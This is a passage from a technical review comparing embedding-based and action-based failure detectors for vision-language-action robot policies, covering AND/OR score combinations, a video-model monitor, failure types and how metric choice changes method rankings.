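| Euclidean neighbours | 71 / 29 | 65 / 20 | 69 / 19 | 45 / 8 |
| FailureSpot | 26 / 20 | 28 / 26 | 30 / 20 | – |
| STAC | 21 / 28 | 26 / 29 | 25 / 22 | – |

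On seen tasks, the distances did as well as the trained probes. As in *SAFE*, the distances used failed rollouts as well as successful ones. On unseen tasks in simulation, the probes lost about 30 to 50 percent of their area under the curve, while the Mahalanobis distance fell below chance when the skill was new. The trained probes therefore transferred to new tasks better than distances to stored embeddings did, but no detector was much better than chance on unseen real tasks.

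STAC's scores fell little or not at all on unseen tasks, but they were already low on seen ones. *FailureSpot* draws on both families. Its network uses the policy's internal features, but is trained first on targets computed from action consistency and magnitude, and then on a small share of rollouts with annotated failure times. It beat SAFE-LSTM on unseen tasks in only one of the five simulated comparisons, with π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10.

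Podolinsky and colleagues re-implemented the baselines with some changes. All the embedding-based scores used features from the vision-language part of the policy, whereas *SAFE* originally used the last layer before the action output. *FailureSpot* had no public code, so they rebuilt the method from its description, and its low scores may partly reflect differences from the original.

### Training and calibrating on shifted rollouts

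SAFECAST, the method from Rajaprakash and colleagues, reruns the policy with distracting objects or reworded instructions. They call the resulting rollouts contrast sets. In simulation, the method discards training rollouts whose hand movements are nearly identical to those in rollouts it already has. It then adds the new rollouts to the probe's training data, to the successful rollouts that set the threshold, or to both.

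The simulated tests used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts per policy. The real tests used a Franka arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The reported ROC-AUC was:

| Where the contrast sets were added | π₀, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π₀, real | π₀-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (SAFE) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Training | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Calibration | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
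| Both | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

These values can't be compared with ROC-AUC values elsewhere, because they cover only the part of the curve between the thresholds for target false-alarm rates of 10 and 90 percent. If the actual false-alarm rates matched the targets, a random score would get 0.40 instead of 0.50. The results for π₀ on the real robot may therefore be no better than chance.

When only the calibration data changed, the reported ROC-AUC rose in all four settings, although the probe's scores stayed the same. The gain must come from the shape of the time-varying threshold or from the thresholds covering more of the curve, so it does not show that the probe had learned to recognise failures better. The row for training alone is better evidence of improvement in the probe itself.

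The extra data did improve F1 at a given threshold. For π₀ on the real robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with both changes and to 0.58 with contrast sets in training only, but constant alarms would have scored 0.73. For π₀-FAST, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

More varied contrast sets did not always improve results. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that combining distracting objects with reworded instructions gave the best F1 for both simulated policies, but for π₀ the combination had a lower ROC-AUC (0.28) than either change alone (0.47 and 0.44). Replacing these changes with a wider range of lighting, table textures and sentence forms mostly lowered F1. For π₀ on the real robot, they got better results by training the probe entirely in simulation and using real contrast sets only to set the threshold than by training on scarce real data. This raised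 F1 from 0.48 to 0.52 and ROC-AUC from 0.23 to 0.41.

SAFECAST is evidence that better training data helps embedding-based probes, but it tested no action-based scores, so it doesn't show that the probes beat them. Its SAFE baseline also seems to differ from the original. Rajaprakash and colleagues describe a probe that scores each step separately, whereas SAFE-MLP adds up its outputs over the rollout.

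### Instructions that forbid an action

Rajaprakash and colleagues also reversed the goal, for instance by telling π₀ to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate. Its success rate fell from the 90s to the 50s. A policy that ignores the negation may carry out the familiar task with nothing unusual in its actions.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) measured how often detectors catch this. An entropy score flagged only 21 percent of the 95 rollouts in which the robot did what the instruction forbade. A probe that reads the goal from the policy's activations flagged all 95, but it also flagged all 25 rollouts in which the robot stalled instead, so a rule that searches the instruction for the word "not" would do as well.

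The goal probe was more useful when the instruction redirected the robot to a different goal. Its ROC-AUC was 0.88, which was 0.13 higher than that of a probe trained to predict success and 0.29 higher than that of entropy. However, a separate probe that used only vision and text features from outside the policy performed about as well. A detector could therefore catch these failures about as well without access to the policy's hidden states.

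## Whether combining the two families helps

Embedding-based and action-based scores rise for different reasons, so a detector that uses both might do better than one that uses either alone. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same moment (AND). Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold (OR). Zhu and colleagues train a small model to weight the two kinds of signal.

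The measured gains from combining the two families are modest. The AND combination beats the best single score on average, but only because of one task with ten successful rollouts. The OR combination gives earlier alarms on one of two policies, but does not separate failures from successes better than the stronger of its two scores. The learned weighting improves ROC-AUC by 1.5 points over embeddings alone.

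### False alarms under AND and OR

If a designer calibrates each score so that it flags at most a share d of successful rollouts, AND's false-alarm rate is also at most d, because AND flags a rollout only when both scores do. OR flags a rollout when either score does, so its rate is at most 2d. When both scores have a false-alarm rate of exactly d, OR's rate ranges from d, if their false alarms always coincide, to 2d, if they never do. It is 2d − d² if the false alarms are independent. With d = 0.05, OR would therefore flag between 5 and 10 percent of successes.

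Calibrating each score at d/2 brings the error rate of OR back under d, but it requires more data. With n calibration rollouts, the conformal bound cannot go below 1/(n + 1), so a 5 percent target requires at least 19 rollouts and a 2.5 percent target at least 39. Seligmann and colleagues had 20 calibration rollouts for each real task and calibrated both scores at 5 percent, which leaves OR with a bound of about 10 percent.

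AND, by contrast, can raise fewer false alarms than the target allows. If false alarms are independent and each score has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, AND flags at most 0.25 percent of successes. Each score's rate could rise to 22 percent and AND would still stay below 5 percent. However, AND misses every failure that either score misses. Independence is not guaranteed, so it is safer to merge the scores before calibrating. Once both are on a common scale, the smaller score exceeds a threshold exactly when both do, and the larger exceeds it exactly when at least one does. Calibrating the smaller score for AND, or the larger for OR, gives both rules the same bound d. The AND and OR detectors discussed here all use separately calibrated thresholds.

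### AND in FIPER

FIPER combines RND-OE, the novelty of the observation embedding, with ACE, the entropy of sampled actions. Römer and colleagues tried both rules with three types of threshold, averaged over their five tasks:

| Rule | Threshold | TWA | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Time-varying band | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
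| AND | Constant | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| AND | Per step | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| OR | Time-varying band | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| OR | Constant | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| OR | Per step | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With per-step thresholds, raising an alarm when either score did flagged 95 percent of successful runs. Combining two scores this way can double the target false-alarm rate, but the calibration targets were only 1 to 10 percent, so doubling would account for at most 20 percent. Per-step thresholds and changed scenes had already pushed each score's false-alarm rate far above its target.

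We also learn little from comparing the rules at identical thresholds, because OR always raises at least as many alarms as AND. AND with per-step thresholds and OR with constant thresholds make a better comparison because they caught similar shares of failures, 91 and 93 percent. AND left 65 percent of successes unflagged and OR left 43 percent, but OR raised its alarms earlier.

The more demanding comparison is with ACE alone:

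| Task | TWA, ACE / AND | Balanced accuracy, ACE / AND | Successes left unflagged, ACE / AND | Detection time, ACE / AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.32 |
| Stacking | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.28 |
| PushT | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Pretzel (real) | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
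| PushChair (real) | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.60 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.27 |
| Average | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

On the three simulated tasks, which have 1,500 test rollouts, adding RND-OE to ACE changed almost nothing. The two real tasks have 20 test rollouts each. On PushChair, AND, which raises an alarm only when both scores do, avoided false alarms on about three of the ten successes. Its lead in average TWA depends on those three, since without PushChair ACE alone averages 0.62 and AND 0.60. On Pretzel, AND did worse than ACE alone because requiring RND-OE to agree delayed the average alarm from 13 to 33 percent of the maximum length and prevented less than one false alarm in ten successes.

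RND-OE probably made so little difference in simulation because it was nearly always over its threshold. With per-step thresholds, OR flagged 95 percent of successes and AND flagged 35 percent. If ACE flagged about 44 percent, as it did alone, RND-OE must have flagged at least 95 − 44 + 35 = 86 percent. This figure is rough because the windows may have differed between the tests. A novelty score that is high in most successes will also be high in most failures, whatever causes them, so AND's high detection rate is weaker evidence than Römer and colleagues take it to be for their claim that failures combine unfamiliar observations with uncertain actions.

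Tuning may account for some of the average gain. AND uses two windows, and Römer and colleagues chose 25 and 50 steps based on results on the test tasks. If they searched every pair of windows up to 50, AND had 7,500 settings to choose from, compared with 150 for a single score. They also tried a weighted sum of the two normalised scores, but it did no better and would need a weight tuned for each task.

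### OR in VLA-FAIL

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either LLMD, the last-layer distance, or ACC, the disagreement between successive chunks, exceeds its threshold. Threshold-free metrics require a single score, but LLMD and ACC have different units. Seligmann and colleagues therefore replace each value with its rank among all values of the same score and take the smaller of the two ranks. For example, a moment that ranks 3rd on LLMD and 400th on ACC gets a combined rank of 3. This acts as an OR only if rank 1 is the most alarming value.

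A threshold at rank 50 flags the 50 most alarming moments by LLMD and the 50 most alarming by ACC. This doesn't require knowing which score is better, but it gives the weaker score as many alarms as the stronger one. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't optimal. For π₀.₅ on the real Kitchen task, the AUCPR was 0.99 for ACC, 0.62 for LLMD and only 0.74 for the combination.

Averages over the four LIBERO-Plus suites, where a high AUCPR and a low AUCPDT are better, were:

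| Score | X-VLA, AUCPR | X-VLA, AUCPDT | π₀.₅, AUCPR | π₀.₅, AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMD or ACC | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ACE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

On X-VLA, OR had the best AUCPDT of any detector and beat both of its parts on all four suites, but its margin over LLMD was never more than 0.03. Its AUCPR was slightly below ACC's. On π₀.₅, OR did not beat ACC on either average. ACE had the best AUCPDT there, but it requires 32 action samples per step.

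The real-robot results are similar. Across the 12 task-policy pairs, OR beat both parts on AUCPR in three cases and on AUCPDT in two. Its AUCPR averages 0.86, compared with 0.89 for ACC and 0.82 for LLMD, and its AUCPDT averages 0.25, compared with about 0.26 for each part. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination works well on nearly all tasks. Detection timing partly supports this. On Drawer with X-VLA, for example, OR's AUCPDT was 0.22, much closer to LLMD's 0.19 than to ACC's 0.33. AUCPR doesn't support the conclusion, because ACC was never more than 0.07 below LLMD, whereas OR was 0.25 below ACC on Kitchen.

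At fixed thresholds, the two scores' false alarm rates roughly add up when the scores are combined, as expected. Each score had a target false alarm rate of 5 percent. The published balanced accuracy and recall on LIBERO-Plus imply that ACC flagged 5.7 percent of successes on average, and OR flagged 9.5 percent. OR also caught 89 percent of failures, compared with 81 percent for ACC, but most of that gain came from two of the eight suite-policy pairs. These averages are approximate because some of the published rates for OR are slightly inconsistent with those of its component scores.

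For π₀.₅ on the real Drawer task, ACC flagged 25 percent of successes, LLMD 12 percent and their OR combination 33 percent, so the false alarms rarely coincided. OR caught the most failures, but its balanced accuracy was 0.68, below LLMD's 0.74. On Kitchen, LLMD caught only 1 percent of π₀.₅'s failures, and adding it to ACC raised the false-alarm rate from 7 to 12 percent without catching any more failures. OR worked best on Stack T with the same policy, where the two scores caught 35 and 53 percent of failures separately and 66 percent together. There were no false alarms, but only about 12 successes were left for testing after calibration.

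### A learned weighting in VLA-Scope

AND and OR compare each score with its own threshold, so neither can use the fact that one score is just below its threshold and the other far above. A weighted sum can. The logistic regression in VLA-Scope computes

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ))),

where xⱼ are the input features and the weights wⱼ and the constant b come from training on successful and failed rollouts. Zhu and colleagues use 53 features:

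- 14 action statistics: the average size of each translation and rotation command and its average change between steps, the average gripper command, and how often the gripper switches.
- 32 numbers that summarise the policy's hidden states, averaged from step 10 onwards.
- Seven indicators for the kind of disturbance, such as a moved camera or a new layout, which a separate classifier predicts from the first image and the instruction.

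They retrained the model with parts removed and tested it on held-out tasks after 60 actions. Results are in percent:

| Inputs | ROC-AUC | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, hidden states and shift category | 85.0 | 70.7 | 12.5 |
| Hidden states and shift category | 83.4 | 72.1 | 16.6 |
| Actions and shift category | 79.1 | 63.2 | 14.7 |
| Actions only | 77.6 | 63.3 | 14.0 |
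| Shift category only | 67.4 | 58.6 | 24.8 |

Adding hidden states to actions and shift category raised ROC-AUC by 5.9 points, while adding actions to hidden states and shift category raised it by only 1.5. At the fixed risk threshold of 0.5, adding the action features lowered the false-alarm rate by about four percentage points and the detection rate by slightly more than one. These ablations are more informative than the AND and OR comparisons because every version used the same training data and ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. But the ten tasks are very similar, so the action features might be more or less useful on other tasks.

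The shift category can predict failure without any information about how the attempt is going, because the policy failed in 77.5 percent of rollouts with a moved camera but only 27.5 percent with a changed layout. The classifier learned the same seven disturbances that the test uses, so it would still give a new kind of disturbance one of those seven labels, and the resulting adjustment to the risk would be misleading.

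The combined score is also still an unsteady alarm. The table counts an alarm only if the risk exceeded 0.5 at step 60. If earlier crossings also count, as in most other studies, the detector caught 83.5 percent of failures but flagged 50.7 percent of successes. By design, the full VLA-Scope system computes a risk only if the initial scene or instruction looks unfamiliar, which excluded 216 of the 1,400 disturbed rollouts, including 45 failures.

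### Adding a video monitor in Sentinel

Sentinel combines STAC with a signal from outside the policy. Along with video of the attempt so far, Agia and colleagues give its vision-language model a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the model judges whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm. Each cell gives the share of failures caught and then the share of successes left unflagged:

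| Test | STAC | Video monitor | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Close Box, mostly stalled or misdirected failures | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Cover Object | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Push Chair (real) | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

The combination's false-alarm rate is again close to the sum of the two monitors' rates. In the first Close Box test, adding the video monitor to STAC raised the detection rate by one percentage point and the false-alarm rate by seven, so overall accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.91. STAC had the better balanced accuracy of the two monitors in that test, and the video monitor did in the second Close Box test and on Cover Object. The combination clearly beat the better monitor only in the second Close Box test, but it was never more than about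 three points behind. Someone who doesn't know how a robot will fail may reasonably accept a few more false alarms to avoid relying on the worse monitor.

A detector that raises too many false alarms can still ruin an OR combination. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Cover Object after comparing three models on the test tasks. On Cover Object, GPT-4o flagged 95 percent of successes as failures, so Sentinel would have been useless with it. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. Agia and colleagues also chose OR because GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, and STAC could raise an alarm without waiting for it.

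### Why the studies favour different rules

The scores combined in FIPER had much higher false-alarm rates than those in VLA-FAIL. In FIPER, ACE alone flagged 44 percent of successes and RND-OE probably flagged most of them, so combining the two required AND, which removes alarms. In VLA-FAIL, constant thresholds with a target of 5 percent kept each score's false-alarm rate near that level on LIBERO-Plus, so the combined rate could stay low even with OR, which adds alarms. Swapping the rules would have worked badly. An AND of LLMD and ACC would have missed nearly every failure on Blocks, because LLMD alone caught so few there.

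Smoothing also affects AND, which needs both scores to be high at the same time. FIPER's windows of 25 and 50 steps keep a score high long after the event that raised it. LLMD has no smoothing and often rises early, whereas ACC rises slowly, so the two may never be above their thresholds together. OR uses the first alarm from either score, which suits this pair and explains why OR's advantage appears mainly in AUCPDT.

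The right choice also depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Römer and colleagues contrast surgical assistance, where a late or missed alarm can lead to injury, with a warehouse, where a misplaced object does little harm and a person has to check every false alarm. They recommend OR with constant thresholds for dangerous settings. Based on their results, if half of all rollouts fail, switching from AND with per-step thresholds to OR with constant ones catches about one more failure per 100 rollouts and adds 11 false alarms. The switch is then justified only if a missed failure is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one rollout in ten fails, a missed failure would have to be about 100 times as bad. Both figures ignore the value of OR's earlier alarms.

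### What a fair test needs

A combination should be compared with the best single score at the same false-alarm rate. In FIPER, the AND combination flagged 35 percent of successes and ACE flagged 44 percent, so ACE's threshold would have to be raised until it also flagged 35 percent. The remaining difference in detection rate and timing would then show what RND-OE contributes. In VLA-FAIL, ACC's threshold would have to be lowered until it flagged 9.5 percent of successes on LIBERO-Plus, as the OR combination did. ACC's average AUCPR, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is higher than OR's on both policies, which suggests that ACC would then match OR on detection. OR would probably still raise alarms earlier on X-VLA.

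The single score also needs as much tuning as the combination, and researchers should choose it on separate rollouts, because picking the best score in hindsight biases the comparison against the combination. A useful control would be to combine two scores from the same family, such as ACE and STAC. If that pair gained as much as ACE with RND-OE, the benefit would come from adding a second score rather than from mixing embeddings with actions.

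## Which failures each kind of score catches

Combining two scores helps only if they miss different failures. A score's formula suggests which failures it should miss, but few studies report detection rates by failure type. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where one type of failure was common, or from researchers' descriptions of individual recordings.

### Jerky and wavering motion

Seligmann and colleagues plot the planned hand positions from two π₀.₅ rollouts on Blocks. In the successful rollout, the unexecuted end of each chunk usually coincides with the start of the next. In the failed rollout, consecutive chunks lead to clearly different positions. A consistency score measures this disagreement between chunks directly, so it should rise. An embedding distance should rise only if the scene was already unusual, or if the resulting jerky motion moves the hand or the blocks into positions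 the demonstrations did not cover.

ACC, the paper's consistency score, beat LLMD, its last-layer distance, on Blocks with both policies. The paper also describes rapid, jerky motion on Kitchen, but there ACC did better only with π₀.₅, catching 89 percent of failures to LLMD's 1 percent. With X-VLA, both scores caught every failure. Jerky motion and a high embedding distance can therefore occur together. In one recording, LLMD raised the alarm first, because ACC rises only when disagreement persists. In another, the features stayed close to the training data while the plans kept changing, and only ACC raised an alarm.

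Some action-based scores miss wavering. In the Close Box trials, where most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99 percent of failures, but the variance of sampled action chunks caught only 26 percent. Variance can miss wavering because a policy can produce tightly clustered samples at every step and still switch plans between steps.

### Endless retries and default motions

A robot that closes its gripper on air, withdraws and tries again may follow the same plan each time. Successive chunks then agree, so a consistency score stays low. Seligmann and colleagues report that LLMD tends to catch more failures than ACC on tasks where the policy endlessly repeats a failed action or falls back on "default" actions that do not fit the scene. They do not name the tasks, but Drawer with X-VLA is a likely candidate, since LLMD caught 96 percent of failures there and ACC caught 40 percent.

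The reason an embedding distance would rise is less obvious. LLMD is computed from one observation at a time, so repetition alone cannot affect it. A hand above a block looks much the same on the tenth attempt as on the first, and the demonstrations contain many such moments. LLMD might rise because of whatever makes the attempts fail, such as an unfamiliar object.

On Drawer, LLMD seems to have done more than flag unfamiliar scenes. X-VLA failed in about 25 of 87 rollouts, and 38 of the 87 had changed scenes, so at least 13 rollouts with changed scenes succeeded. Some of these went into the calibration set, but LLMD flagged only about three of the successful rollouts outside that set, whether or not the scene had changed. This may be because last-layer features also encode the planned movement. A default movement would then stand out because the demonstrations never paired it with that scene.

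Results from other studies fit the weak performance of consistency scores on retries. *FailureSpot* found that π₀ tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps, and in *SAFE*, the consistency score STAC did slightly worse than guessing on π₀'s unseen tasks.

### Confident mistakes and ignored instructions

Agia and colleagues divide failures into two categories. In an erratic failure, the policy's plans are inconsistent over time, so the robot may knock things over or end up in a state that is hard to reset. Every other failure is a task-progress failure, in which the policy sticks to a plan that does not solve the task. The robot may stall, drift away or put an object in the wrong place. The division therefore groups together some very different failures.

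One such failure can occur in PushT when the T-shaped block stops partly over the target but in the wrong orientation. If the policy then leaves it there, successive plans agree and sampled actions may cluster tightly. Scenes with the block near its target are also common in the training data, so an embedding distance may stay low. Seligmann and colleagues confirm that some failures remain consistent in both features and actions for so long that ACC and LLMD both miss them or detect them late.

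Agia and colleagues measured how often STAC catches task-progress failures. Across two simulated test sets where these failures were most common, it caught 44 percent. Their remedy is the vision-language model that watches the robot on video. With the model added, Sentinel caught 93 percent, while its false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. The prompt asks the model to work in four steps:

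1. Write questions whose answers would describe how the robot and the relevant objects moved.
2. Answer them from the video.
3. Judge whether the robot can still finish, given the elapsed time and the time limit.
4. Output "ok" or "failure".

GPT-4o needs the video to tell successes from failures. When it received only one image, it flagged every Close Box rollout, including the successes. With video, it left 91 percent of successes unflagged. For Cover Object, Agia and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts. One prompt included a video of a successful attempt, and another included images of the finished task.

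The monitor is slow. With resized boxes, it raised the alarm after an average of 21 seconds in a trial limited to 24, compared with 15 seconds for STAC. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. The task description can also tip the monitor off to the likely failure. For Push Chair, the prompt specified that the chair should move in a fairly straight line without rotating, and Römer and colleagues report that the task fails when the chair rotates.

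An ignored instruction can be even harder to detect from embeddings or actions, because the robot may carry out a familiar task perfectly. In the Mixer task from Seligmann and colleagues, the instruction names the cup to use. With π₀.₅, ACC caught 17 percent of failures, LLMD 24 percent and the two together 33 percent. Action entropy (ACE) caught 77 percent and flagged only 1 percent of successes. If many of these failures involved the wrong cup, the sampled actions may have been split between the two cups, but the results do not separate wrong cups from other mistakes.

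Entropy did much worse in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, where it flagged only 21 percent of the rollouts in which the robot did what the instruction forbade. Entropy can reveal when a policy is undecided between two goals, but not when it is confidently pursuing the wrong one.

### Choosing between valid plans

In Stacking, the robot can arrange three blocks in six ways. Römer and colleagues illustrate how STAC rises when the policy settles on one of them. An embedding distance should change little if the demonstrations covered all six arrangements.

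One might expect STAC to raise many false alarms on such tasks. Instead, it mostly missed failures:

| Task | STAC: failures caught | STAC: successes flagged | ACE: failures caught | ACE: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 9% | 14% | 76% | 46% |
| Stacking | 35% | 4% | 84% | 39% |
| PushT | 49% | 7% | 99% | 57% |

Calibration probably explains this. The successful rollouts used to set the threshold contain the same moments of choice, so the threshold is above the peaks those moments cause. A failing policy has to produce even larger disagreements to trigger an alarm. On Sorting, an alarm was more likely in a success than in a failure. Römer and colleagues also end a Sorting rollout as soon as a block falls off the table and misses its box, which leaves less time for an alarm.

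STAC can still be useful when a policy has several valid plans. The PushT policy has learned to approach the block from different directions, yet STAC had the best timestep-wise accuracy (TWA) on that task, 0.58 against 0.56 for ACE. STAC led because it raised few false alarms. ACE caught twice as many failures and caught them earlier, but it also flagged more than half of the successes.

The 15-step window may also put STAC at a disadvantage on such tasks. When the policy chooses a plan, the score peaks briefly. That peak can dominate a short window but adds little to a sum over the whole rollout, where steady jitter builds up.

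### Unfamiliar but harmless scenes

A useful failure score should be higher in a failure under ordinary conditions than in a success under unfamiliar ones. Römer and colleagues tested this by dividing rollouts into four groups, according to whether the policy succeeded and whether they had changed the scene. They expected scores to rise in this order:

success, familiar ≤ success, unfamiliar < failure, familiar ≤ failure, unfamiliar.

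The middle comparison, between unfamiliar successes and familiar failures, matters most because a score that only measures novelty would rate the successes as more likely to fail. Judging by the success rates, the simulated tasks provided about 430 unfamiliar successes and 180 familiar failures, though only 11 of those failures came from Sorting. Römer and colleagues found that the failures scored clearly higher on both ACE and RND-OE, their novelty score on observation embeddings. The gap was larger for RND-OE than for the other two embedding-based scores, and larger for ACE than for the other two action-based ones.

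The main comparison includes the two real tasks, which had no test rollouts in familiar scenes, so they contributed only to the unfamiliar groups. A separate plot of only the simulated tasks avoids this imbalance. In that plot, high values of both scores were still much more common in familiar failures than in unfamiliar successes.

Despite a gap between averages, RND-OE falsely flagged 74 percent of all successes on Sorting, 58 percent on Stacking and 69 percent on PushT. These rates combine successes in familiar and changed scenes, so they do not show how many of the false alarms came from the changed scenes.

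When the boxes in Close Box were resized, all three embedding distances flagged every successful run as a failure, while STAC flagged 7 percent and nearest-sample consistency, another action-based score, flagged 73 percent. FAIL-Detect's learned scores also flagged successful runs with crumpled towels and towels of a new colour, although the policy's slow, jerky motion may have caused some of those alarms.

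### Faults that appear only mid-task

Some faults, such as a twisted rope in the Pretzel task from Römer and colleagues, do not show in the first image. A novelty score should stay low at first and rise once the rope springs back and is visibly out of place. An action-based score should rise if the policy has no clear plan for the new situation.

ACE caught every Pretzel failure, including the two caused by a twist in the rope. PCA-kmeans also caught them all, but its alarms typically came before any twist could show, so it flagged the twisted ropes for some other reason. RND-OE missed about two of the ten failures and STAC about three, but the published rates do not show whether the missed failures included the twisted ropes.

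Failed grasps are more common and often caused failures in Stacking, where the embedding-based scores differed widely. RND-OE caught 98 percent of failures but flagged 58 percent of successes, while logpZO caught 48 percent of failures and flagged 10 percent of successes. In a FAIL-Detect recording, however, logpZO jumped when a nut slipped out of the gripper.

Thresholds that change over time can help detect failed grasps. An empty gripper is normal early in a task but unusual when the robot should be carrying a block. Römer and colleagues say time-varying thresholds are more sensitive to such moments. But if the robot succeeds on its second try, everything afterwards happens later than in the calibration rollouts, which may trigger a false alarm.

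### Whether the scores catch different rollouts

Huang and colleagues used a Venn diagram to show which failed π₀.₅ rollouts in RoboCasa each of three detectors caught. ActProbe, their action-based probe, caught most of the failures that SAFE-MLP and RND-OE caught, as well as some that both missed. This is evidence against the idea that each family catches only its own kind of failure. But the diagram does not label failure types, and its overlaps depend on how readily each detector raises an alarm, since a detector that flagged every rollout would catch every failure the others caught.

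Failures of different policies also seem to share some action patterns. An ActProbe trained on GR00T and applied to π₀.₅ without retraining had a first-quarter ROC-AUC of 58 to 70 percent, depending on the task category. That is above chance but too low for a reliable alarm.

The detection rates from Seligmann and colleagues give a rough estimate of the share of failures that both ACC and LLMD catch. If ACC catches 35 percent of failures, LLMD catches 53 percent and at least one of them catches 66 percent, then both catch 22 percent. The table omits Cups because the published rates for the two policies are identical, which is probably a copying error.

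| Task | Policy | Only ACC | Only LLMD | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 45% | 5% | 2% | 48% |
| Blocks | π₀.₅ | 79% | 0% | 3% | 18% |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 0% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Drawer | π₀.₅ | 8% | 19% | 42% | 31% |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Kitchen | π₀.₅ | 88% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Stack T | X-VLA | 2% | 0% | 87% | 11% |
| Stack T | π₀.₅ | 13% | 31% | 22% | 34% |
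| Mixer | X-VLA | 3% | 2% | 87% | 8% |
| Mixer | π₀.₅ | 9% | 16% | 8% | 67% |

In most rows, the two scores caught nearly the same failures, or one caught almost everything the other did. The exceptions were π₀.₅ on Stack T, Mixer and, to a lesser extent, Drawer, where each score caught a substantial share of failures that the other missed. The scores therefore complement each other more across tasks and policies than within a single task. Some of the low rates may be due to a single unusual calibration rollout that raised the threshold, rather than to the type of failure.

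### Failure types and score families

The table below separates consistency scores from scores based on the spread of samples because the two often behave differently. An entry is "measured" if a study gives a rate for a test set where the situation was labelled or common, "qualitative" if researchers described the result from rollouts or illustrations, and "inferred" if the result follows from the formula or indirect evidence.

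| Situation | Embedding-based | Action-based: consistency | Action-based: variance or entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerky or wavering motion | Depends on the policy (measured) | Catches most failures (measured) | Variance misses most failures (measured) |
| Endless retries or default motions | Distance catches more than consistency (qualitative) | Misses more than distance (qualitative) | Low if the policy is sure of each attempt (inferred) |
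| Confident stop or smooth mistake | Distance can miss it (qualitative) | STAC catches 44% (measured) | Variance catches none on Cover Object (measured) |
| Ignored instruction | Distance can miss it (qualitative) | Can miss it (qualitative) | Entropy catches 21% when the robot does what is forbidden (measured) |
| Choice between valid plans | Little effect (inferred) | STAC rises when the policy chooses (qualitative) | Rises while several options remain (inferred) |
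| Unfamiliar but harmless scene | Distance flags every success with resized boxes (measured) | STAC flags 7% of those successes (measured) | Variance flags none of them (measured) |
| Twisted rope | Rises once the twist is visible (inferred) | Rises if the policy changes its plan (inferred) | Entropy catches both cases (measured) |
| Failed grasp | From 48% to nearly all caught, depending on the score (measured) | STAC catches 35% (measured) | Entropy catches 84% (measured) |

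## How metrics and test set-up change the ranking

Two researchers can rank the methods differently from the same alarms on the same rollouts if their metrics measure different things. Rollout length, task difficulty, thresholds and re-implemented baselines can also change the ranking, and all of these differed between the studies.

### The same alarms under different metrics

Suppose five rollouts fail and five succeed, with time scaled so that the timeout is 1. Detector E flags all five failures and two of the successes, each at time 0.2. Detector A flags all five failures at time 0.7 and none of the successes.

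| Metric | Detector E | Detector A |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80 | (1 + 1)/2 = **1.00** |
| F1 | 0.83 | **1.00** |
| TWA, which gives later alarms less credit | (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = **0.70** | (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy, counting only first-quarter alarms | (1 + 0.6)/2 = **0.80** | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 |

A wins on the first two metrics and E on the last two. The TWA result depends on when the alarms come. If A's alarms came at 0.55 instead of 0.7, its TWA would be 0.725 and A would win. F1 depends on how often the policy fails. If one rollout in ten failed and E kept its detection and false-alarm rates, its F1 would drop from 0.83 to 0.36, while its balanced accuracy and TWA would stay the same.

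None of these metrics accounts for when the robot made its mistake. If the mistake came at 0.3, only E warns before it. If it came at 0.9, both do, and A's warning may be early enough.

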